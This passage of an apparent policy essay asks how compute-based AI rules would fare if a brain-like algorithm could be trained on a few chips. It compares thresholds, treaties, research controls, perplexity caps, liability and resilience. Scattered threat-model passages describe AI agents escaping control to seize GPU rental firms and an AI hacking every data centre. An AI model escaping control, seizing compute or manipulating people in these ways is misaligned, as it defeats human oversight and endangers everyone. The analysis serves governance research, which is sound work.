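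The skill needed to train such a system would spread more slowly than its files. Training on tens of thousands of chips is difficult engineering that few people have done, but a system that trains on six chips would avoid most of that difficulty. People copying the system would still have to get an unfamiliar algorithm to work, which could be hard if it fails whenever one part is slightly wrong. AI models that write code well would help with this too, though they have had little training on unpublished methods.

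### How quickly followers catch up today

Some companies publish the weights of their models, which lets anyone download, run and modify them. The time these open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how fast AI abilities spread now.

- On general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate.
- On the length of tasks that models can complete, the lag is about 4.4 months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).
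- On cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months. The UK government's AI institute found four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- The newest count is from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who measured the number of days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177.

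These scores may understate open models' lag. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores.

These figures also don't show how quickly small groups learn to train such models. The followers are mostly companies that can afford large training runs, and they still depend on chips. EconoTimes reported in November that new American limits on advanced computing could lengthen the time between releases at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI from six months to twelve or more. But once one follower publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train one. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it.

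In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the lag is short because data drives most progress and followers can collect it by distilling a rival's model through its public service. They can't copy training tricks this way, so he infers that those tricks matter less.

If he is right, a brain-like algorithm could spread differently, because its advantage would be how it learns. Rivals could train an LLM on its answers, but the LLM would pick up only some of what the algorithm had worked out, not how to work out new things from so little experience. If the developers never released a product, as Byrnes expects, rivals would have no answers to collect. So the method could stay with its developers for longer than today's abilities stay with theirs. If it leaked, it could spread much faster than those abilities do, because copying it wouldn't take a giant cluster, trillions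 of words or thousands of expert examples.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. A company four months ahead has only a modest advantage if takeoff lasts two years, but if takeoff lasts a few weeks, it could have a superintelligence before anyone else has started.

### Would large developers protect everyone else?

Some people accept that careless groups will eventually build dangerous AI but expect careful companies and governments to protect the world with stronger AI. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a leading developer using its best model to find software vulnerabilities and help fix them before weaker models can exploit them. The lag of six to seven months in cyber skills suggests that defenders currently have about that long to do this.

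Defenders would also have far more hardware. Ten thousand small groups with six H100s each would have 60,000 chips in total, while OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.7 million in December 2025.

But the defence has to work against all of them. If n groups each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10,000 groups each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, a disaster that year is almost certain. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, each group's chance would have to be about one in a million. Defense is easier than it would be if each group had to be stopped separately, because one measure can protect against many groups at once. For example, fixing a flaw in a program makes it safer from every attacker who would have used that flaw.

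Byrnes doubts that large developers would do enough even if they had powerful AI firmly under their control. They might fail to coordinate, they might not try, or attack might be much easier than defence. He compares the problem to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. He observes that the world's many capable people and powerful institutions haven't managed to ban this work, that most of them aren't trying to, and that a few make the problem worse.

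The comparison shows that being able to prevent a harm doesn't guarantee that anyone will, but companies have stronger reasons to prevent some harms than others. A cloud provider loses money when attackers break into its computers, whereas nobody earns much by preventing a pandemic. Even the commercial incentive can be too weak. Nanos and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warning that smaller companies that rent out GPUs have limited cybersecurity. He thinks AI agents that escape control could take over one of these companies to run more copies of themselves, and he wants every developer of a model with strong cyber abilities to help prevent it.

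Pilz's team also identify obstacles to using AI for defense. It might need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which raises legal and privacy problems, and developers might be unable to trust their strongest models with the job. If careful companies slow down to make their systems safe, less careful ones will catch up.

They conclude that in some fields even a better and more widely deployed model might not stop an attacker. Where defence is possible, its success depends heavily on how long defenders have between discovering a dangerous ability and others gaining it. With LLMs they have had months. If a small group finds a brain-like algorithm and posts it online, large developers will learn of it at the same time as everyone else. They would have more chips to run it on, but no time to prepare.

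## What would happen to rules based on computing power?

To prevent a disaster, and not only defend against one, a government would need to know who was training a dangerous system. The main laws for identifying such systems in advance rely on counting FLOP. This approach depends on powerful AI taking a lot of computation to train, which would no longer be true if Byrnes is right.

### Why policy came to rest on compute

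Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the things a developer needs, mainly data, algorithms and chips. Once someone publishes an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. Chips are easier to control, for four reasons:

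- Governments can detect them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building with its own cooling.
- Their owners can exclude people. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Officials can count them and calculate how many operations they perform.
- They come from a concentrated supply chain. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, TSMC manufactured most of the advanced chips, and only ASML made the machines needed to print them.

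If training took ten H100s, detection would be the first part of rules based on computing power to fail. Ten H100s and their servers draw about 13 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten American homes. No satellite could pick them out, and a developer who rented them would look like an ordinary small customer to the cloud company.

A government could still keep any particular chip from people it distrusted, but if a project needed only ten chips, the government would have to stop all of those people from getting any ten. The world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, plus gaming cards in millions of homes. Smugglers are thought to have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, enough for 66,000 ten-chip projects.

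A regulator could still calculate the FLOP of a run on ten chips from how long the chips ran, but would first have to learn that the run had happened.

The supply chain would also stay concentrated, which would give governments power over future chips but not those already sold. Using that power against small projects would also mean controlling gaming cards, which Sastry and colleagues advise against. Data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so rules aimed only at them affect very few people. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone might link many gaming cards to train a model, and say governments may then need other tools.

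### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest general thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

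The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Providers of models above it that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

The EU's 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties on schedule, according to the National Law Review. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

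California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter reporting duties, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

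New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The first version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, adopts California's definition of a covered model (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It replaces the cost test with a $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

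No federal law sets a similar threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December, he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

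American export controls instead restrict which countries' buyers can get advanced chips, whatever the buyers plan to train. They can limit how many large clusters China builds, but they were never meant to stop a project that needs ten chips.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Because named companies made these promises, they would still apply if one of the six trained a dangerous model with very little compute, but not if a university group or a start-up did.

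### Which brain-like systems would the thresholds catch?

Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is far below every threshold, but other estimates in the debate are not. The table shows each training run's compute as a multiple or fraction of each threshold. The two rows for strongly superhuman AI assume that the method is as efficient as a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s. One row uses the fastest of Greenblatt's rates of improvement, and the other uses the slowest.

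| Training run | FLOP | EU, general-purpose (10^23) | EU, systemic risk (10^25) | California and New York (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10^22 | 1/5 | 1/500 | 1/5,000 |
| 20 years at 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | 1/16 | 1/160 |
| Strongly superhuman, fast improvement | 1.4 × 10^24 | 14 times | 1/7 | 1/70 |
| A first version 1,000 times less efficient than a brain at 10^14 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^25 | 600 times | 6 times | 2/3 |
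| Strongly superhuman, slow improvement | 2.3 × 10^27 | 23,000 times | 230 times | 23 times |

If Greenblatt is right that the first version will be inefficient, the EU's rules would probably cover it, and regulators would have some warning before the method became efficient. If Byrnes is right, a small group could train a human-level system, and perhaps a strongly superhuman one, without reaching any threshold for dangerous models.

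The group might also escape the EU's rules by never becoming a "provider", the party on which the duties fall. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) describes a provider as whoever places a model on the EU market, and Byrnes expects the developers of brain-like AI not to release a product before the AI becomes superintelligent.

California's legislators foresaw part of the problem. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), say that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

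### How low could a threshold go?

The EU nearly adopted a compute threshold that Byrnes's run would have crossed. The Commission's draft guidelines set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, and the final version raised it to 10^23, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission's experts had looked at eight existing models, the smallest with about 600 million parameters, and chose roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*).

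A systemic-risk threshold at 2 × 10^22 FLOP would cover a lot of ordinary research. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about the scale of the larger experiments on synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. At 40% of peak speed, the world's 50 million H100-equivalents perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP every second. If they were used only for training, they could complete up to 86,400 runs at that threshold a day, compared with about 170 at the EU's current threshold and 17 at California's.

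Even that threshold would leave no margin for error. With Byrnes's full hundredfold discount for not simulating neurons, a lifetime of learning would take at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $1,300 of rented computing. That is less than three times the computing used to train one DreamerV3 agent to find diamonds in Minecraft. A threshold low enough to cover such a training run would bring graduate students' game-playing programs close to the level at which rules for the world's most dangerous models apply.

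Regulators would also find out late. EU developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once they reach the threshold or can reasonably foresee reaching it, and Byrnes thinks the whole training run might take about two weeks.

Lowering the threshold for only one type of model would burden fewer people than lowering it for all models. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a weapon. This was workable because officials could tell what data a model was trained on. Nobody can yet define a brain-like algorithm in a similar way, because nobody knows what one would look like.

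Political pressure has mostly been to raise thresholds instead. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. A fixed threshold also covers more models as frontier models grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26.

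Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### Critics, and the case for a first filter

Thresholds have problems even if all future AI resembles today's. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which quotes her, adds that developers can distil a large model into a smaller one that stays under the threshold. They can also fine-tune an existing model with less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it.

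Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more inference, which means letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as one above it. The gains are limited, because older models may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more inference. Counting inference toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would then be above or below it depending on how someone used the model.

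Anthropic's recent disclosure of its training compute supports the critics. If California counts compute the way Anthropic did, most of the company's models fall below the state's threshold, even though Anthropic is one of the world's leading developers.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as an "initial filter". They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk and shouldn't by itself determine what safety measures a developer must take. They think regulators should use it to choose which models to examine more closely, for example by testing what the models can do. Compute suits this purpose well because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, and a threshold spares small developers the paperwork. Heim and Koessler think Hooker pays too little attention to this limited role.

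Their defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because later tests can clear those models. It is much weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous ones, because a model below the threshold may never be tested. The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone would first have to notice the model.

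Heim and Koessler also say that compute tracks capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and that better algorithms may weaken the link gradually. Regulators can adjust to gradual change. But a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes describes would change the architecture and the training method at once, and regulators could then infer almost nothing about what a model could do from the old thresholds.

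### Would compute rules keep their hold on training?

Byrnes thinks rules based on computing power would become much less effective. In *Foom & Doom 1* he grants that governments are probably better off knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run. But he considers this "only marginally helpful", because so many actors could train a superintelligence without a giant data centre.

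*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues instead that better algorithms are unlikely to make compute governance irrelevant, because training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best consumer GPU can supply.

That minimum is lower than it sounds. The essay doesn't give a training time, but 1,000 RTX 4090s running for a year at their 32-bit speed would perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a fortieth of California's. (With 8-bit numbers, the cards could reach the EU's threshold but not California's.) Renting H100s for the same computation would cost about $5.5 million, which many companies could afford. So the first AGI could fall below today's thresholds even if the essay is right about the thousandfold gap. It would exceed them if the essay is also right that human-like learning will mostly take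 more compute than frontier models use now.

The essay expresses much less confidence about inference. It suggests that a trained AGI might fit on a consumer GPU, though it probably couldn't improve itself much further on the same hardware. In that case, compute rules would give governments one good opportunity to act, during training. If the weights leaked afterwards, counting chips would do little to help find the people running them. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about today's models, and it is one of their main reasons for regulating development as well as use.

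Some proposals would cap the size of training runs, not just require developers to report them. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms, because they expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall threefold every year. Forethought replies that if most advances help large runs much more than small ones, algorithmic progress under a cap would be slower than that, so restricting research would be less necessary.

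Byrnes's run would use one-fiftieth of the compute that cap allows, so the cap wouldn't prevent it. The cap might still delay the discovery of the brain's method if that method, like the transformer, looks impressive only in large experiments. But if the method works at small scale, a cap could make it more attractive, as one of the few ways left to build more powerful AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds could encourage people to look for more efficient algorithms, though they think the incentive to do so is already very strong.

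### What control of large clusters would still do

If each copy of an AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a group that trained one on ten H100s could run only about ten copies on them, while the 86 sites that hold about 44% of the world's AI compute could run roughly 20 million. Governments that controlled those sites could stop the developers from quickly renting enough compute for a million copies, though they couldn't prevent the first AGI. They could also deny a small group the chips it would need to train much larger versions. That restriction would matter most if skill improves slowly with compute.

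This would help less if a few AGIs could cause a catastrophe, as Byrnes believes, or if the rules slowed the developers who obeyed them and let secret projects catch up.

Rules aimed at the number of brain-like minds would have to measure clusters, not training runs. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, whatever algorithm it ran. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough for 100,000 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s or a million at 10^14. But the rule covered only chips in a single data centre with very fast connections between them, because training an LLM requires those connections. If each brain-like mind fits on one chip, a large population could work from many small sites with ordinary connections. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting how fast chips can communicate as a way to prevent large training runs, but for the same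 reason this would do little to limit the number of minds.

Learning on the job could bring AI systems back under the existing rules if many copies ran at once. A million copies running at 10^14 FLOP/s each would together reach the thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours and 10^26 in 12 days. If they kept learning and pooled what they learned, much of that computation would arguably be training. California's count of training compute might include it, because that count covers later reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". The EU's might not, because the Act's explanatory text describes training compute as computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment".

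## What could govern general AI that needs little compute?

If ten H100s can train a human-level AI, governments can't use a compute threshold to identify who is training one. They would have to monitor something else or, if they can't, prepare for the result. The table compares the main options by what someone would have to observe, who could evade the measure, what it would cost and when it could work.

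| Option | What someone must observe | Who could evade it | Main cost | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low hardware limits | Every small group of chips | Owners of gaming PCs | Ordinary computing | Before and after discovery |
| Control of research | Ideas, experiments and papers | Small private groups | Freedom to study and publish | Mainly before |
| Rules based on capability or developer | Test results or a company's internal work | Groups nobody knows about | Privacy of companies' work | Once there is a system to test |
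| Liability | A harm and who caused it | Developers who can't pay | Less funding for risky research | The threat before, payment after |
| A secret lead | How close rivals are | Rivals and thieves | Power in few hands | Only after |
| Resilience | Weak points in society's defences | Attackers with new methods | Money | Best before |
| Early safety research | Whether methods suit AI that doesn't exist yet | Developers who ignore it | Money, and possible help to AI builders | Best before |

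### Much lower hardware limits

Governments could go on counting computation but set the limits far lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that does this. They work on MIRI's technical governance team, and their draft is the one whose cap Forethought discusses. Its main limits are:

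- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

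Byrnes's run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and the inspectors would have to refuse it because a new learning algorithm wouldn't be on the list. The treaty, unlike the laws of 2026, would therefore make the project illegal, but it would do little to help anyone find it. At the speed the drafters assume, a cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody would have to declare, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, Byrnes's run in 15 days, and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

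The drafters chose 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many (they cost about $500,000 in 2025) and partly because small clusters are hard to find. They think governments could easily find 100,000 chips in one place, and probably 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

The cluster limit would have to fall fiftyfold, to about a third of an H100, for Byrnes's run to take two years as well. One or two RTX 4090s reach that speed with 8-bit numbers, so inspectors would have to monitor gaming PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

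*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* considers how weak computers would have to be to rule out AGI. It rates a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, as almost certainly safe because a typical person's vocabulary wouldn't fit in its 64 kilobytes of memory. It rates a Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer, as probably safe because programmers have had that much computing power on their desks since the late 1990s without building an AGI. But their failure to build one is weak evidence if what they lacked was an idea.

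The essay expresses uncertainty about the Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobby computer that performs 1.35 × 10^10 FLOP/s. It recommends keeping desktop computers well below that speed, since people could link thousands of them together. Matching one brain would take about 7,400 Pi 4Bs by Byrnes's upper limit, or about 74 with his full discount for not simulating neurons. Meeting the recommended limit would mean ending production of powerful chips and removing existing ones, which the essay says might just create a black market.

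A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as the drafters assume, an AI that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in about four years, which is the level at which monitoring starts. At MIRI's later estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year, the same drop would take between one and two years. But a ban on large runs would probably slow any progress that relies on distilling larger models.

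### Controlling research and publication

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, because they expect other approaches to AI to need far less compute than deep learning. They concede that their agreement "would not be robust" to the success of such an approach. The draft agreement restricts work that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general AI, whatever the method. They name brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, as fields that governments might later add to the restrictions. Countries that signed would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Applied work such as drug discovery would remain legal.

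To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. But they admit that a project on an alternative approach might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

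Byrnes thinks this is the kind of project that will succeed. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says regulation of toy models and online papers is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it were a good idea. A ban on connectomics would also stop a lot of harmless work, because neuroscientists map brains to understand disease and nobody can yet say which of their findings would help someone build an AGI. The ban might still miss the important idea if it came from somewhere else.

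The ban would also have to cover AI systems that do research. When the drafters wrote, it wasn't obvious to them that existing models could do much to advance AI. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Officials would therefore have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which the drafters describe as more invasive than monitoring training.

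Nuclear secrecy is the main precedent for keeping an AI algorithm secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, unless the government releases it. Courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Secrecy would also be less effective for an algorithm than for a bomb design, because building a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, while Byrnes's algorithm would run on chips that shops already sell.

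The history of encryption is less encouraging. Scher and colleagues cite American export rules as a precedent for control, because the government classed encryption as a military item and held back its private use until 1996. Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from export restrictions on an algorithm, which he says completely failed to stop it from spreading before courts struck them down. An appeals court did rule in 1999 that the encryption rules violated the free speech of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

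Both lessons can be right, because the rules slowed commercial products without keeping the mathematics from people who wanted it. Such a delay would help little if a few determined groups could each build an AGI.

Controls on algorithms may also fail if training runs keep growing. Forethought considers a proposal called AI 2040, which would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing progress on algorithms. If the best new methods help large runs most, they will become easier to notice as runs grow. Even a badly built transformer would look about 100 times better than an older network on 2026 computers, so nobody could hide it for long. Forethought therefore expects limits on algorithms to work better alongside limits on compute. But combining them wouldn't make either effective if the brain's method already works well on a few chips.

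One modest part of the draft treaty would help in that case by having each country set up a secure way for researchers to report dangerous discoveries they made by accident. A scientist who found the algorithm could then tell someone without publishing it. This would restrict liberty only slightly, but it relies on the scientist recognising the danger and choosing to report it. Scientists have sometimes shown such restraint. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain risky experiments with recombinant DNA.

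### Could campaigns against LLMs backfire?

Public pressure might discourage some research even without a ban. But Byrnes thinks current campaigns focus so heavily on LLMs that they may help the people he worries about most, researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, almost everyone Byrnes can think of in this line of work already describes it in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" or "robustness". He considers them sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince regulators as well.

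Byrnes's examples show how these researchers present their work, but not that any campaign has brought them money or recruits. He also imagines campaigners replying that people warned about AGI in general for decades, and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about systems they could see for themselves. He has no good answer, but he still favours public education about AI risk that isn't centred on LLMs, mostly because it supports safety research.

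Another reply is that slowing large-scale AI also slows the search for its replacement. Better LLMs can do more of the searching, and Forethought argues that large computers make some new methods easier to recognise. But during a pause in training, anyone looking for a new algorithm would still have today's models and the small computers that Byrnes thinks are enough to test one. So a pause would slow the search most if Greenblatt is right that the first version will need a giant cluster. If Byrnes is right, the delay would be smaller and the side effect would matter more.

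### Rules based on capability or on the developer

Regulators could instead base duties on what an AI can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that doesn't depend on training compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct token a probability p_i at each of N positions, then

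loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, as quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal,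 2026).

Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as a measure of intelligence because a more efficient training method lowers perplexity even when compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute for this reason.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to collaborate, but he sees three drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. And a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary includes these figures for OpenAI's models, with Anthropic's index of their abilities:

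| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but is much less capable than o3. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Regulators would need a standard test before they could set one loss limit for all companies.

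Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

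All of this concerns LLMs. A brain-like AI wouldn't learn by predicting text, and it might do original science while guessing the next word no better than a person does. Its perplexity would make it look like a weak model. Regulators would have to test what it could do, and Byrnes thinks even those tests would be unreliable for an AI that keeps learning. It might fail a test because it had never studied the subject, then work the subject out for itself within days.

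Officials also need to know that a model exists before they can test it, so some rules apply to companies instead of models. New York's revenue threshold and the White House accord both single out large developers. Anthropic has proposed going further by reporting how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations as much access as its own risk teams have.

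Evaluators with that much access could notice a brain-like project of any size, but only if they looked at the results of small experiments. Ten H100s are less than 0.001% of the chips Anthropic was using in December 2025, so a project using ten wouldn't show up in the figures on compute.

A law could cover university groups and start-ups as well by requiring anyone whose system passed a certain test to report it. Honest researchers would then at least know what to do, and the law would restrict people's liberty much less than supervising everyone who studies learning.

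### Liability

Legal liability would make anyone who causes harm pay for it, and it doesn't require inspectors. Byrnes mentions it only in passing, as something that might help a little.

Liability would do little to deter small developers because they can't pay for large disasters. Suppose a group with $1 million in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the group can expect to pay only $1,000, a millionth as much. A large company has far more to lose, so liability would restrain large companies, which governments can already see, much more than small groups they can't. Nobody could enforce liability after a disaster that killed everyone.

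Compulsory insurance could fix part of this. An insurer would charge for the risk in advance and might inspect the work. Universities and investors could refuse to support uninsured projects. Like the reporting duty, the requirement would miss people who worked alone and in secret, and insurers would have no past losses to base their prices on. It could also make harmless research on learning too expensive for the small groups that do much of it.

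### Spending a secret lead on safety

If one careful group found the algorithm first, it could keep the method secret and use its lead to test the AI before anyone else had one. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that this would take excellent secrecy, a big lead and a willingness to give up that lead. Even then, he expects it to slow takeoff by months at best.

A few months would still let the group train several systems and study each before starting the next. But the group couldn't be sure how long it had, because rivals might find the method independently or steal it.

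Secrecy would also limit how the group could use its time, because it couldn't ask outsiders to check its safety methods or publish an honest estimate of the danger. Byrnes doubts that the new AI could make up for this. He argues that by the time the AI could contribute seriously to alignment research, it could invent superintelligence much more easily, because that would take only a little more trial and error. A group that used such an AI to speed up its safety work would therefore have to stop it from inventing superintelligence before that work was finished.

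When the group's lead ran out, others could still build the same kind of AI. The group would have to either share a safety method that every later developer would use, or use its AI to stop them. Byrnes describes an AI that hacks into every data centre on Earth, secures or destroys the chips and then deletes itself. Such an AI, or the people who controlled it, could overpower everyone else, even if the AI chose not to keep that power. Scher and colleagues warn that one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

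Some people want to avoid that concentration of power by banning closed-source AI, so that everyone gets a new method at the same time. Byrnes expects such a ban to make takeoff even sharper, and he doubts that anyone could enforce it against a small group with a few chips.

### Making society more resilient

Governments can make the world harder to damage without knowing who is building an AGI. They can fix vulnerable software, secure data centres and prepare for pandemics now. These measures restrict almost nobody, and they would be useful even if Byrnes is wrong.

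Scher and colleagues support this work but think it can't be enough. In some fields, such as biological weapons, attack may be cheaper than defence. In others, defenders may win eventually but lose at first. People might one day secure all critical software, for example, but AI will probably be able to attack much of it before then. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for, such as new forms of psychological manipulation.

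Byrnes argues that if the new method became public, takeoff would be too fast for anyone to prepare. If it stayed secret, he says, most efforts to strengthen society with the new AI's help couldn't go ahead, because they would reveal that it existed. These obstacles apply to preparations that begin after the discovery. Defenders can already use LLMs to find and repair weaknesses, and that work doesn't have to be secret.

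He also doubts that preparation could keep pace with an AI that went from useless to far beyond human ability within two years. He uses the term "free energy" for everything such an AI could exploit, including unsecured chips, easily manipulated people and business opportunities that others had missed. A society that looks secure to a human attacker might still leave a superintelligence plenty to exploit. Resilience is therefore most valuable if takeoff is slower than Byrnes expects, or if the danger comes from people misusing AIs that are only about as clever as a good scientist.

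### Doing the safety research in advance

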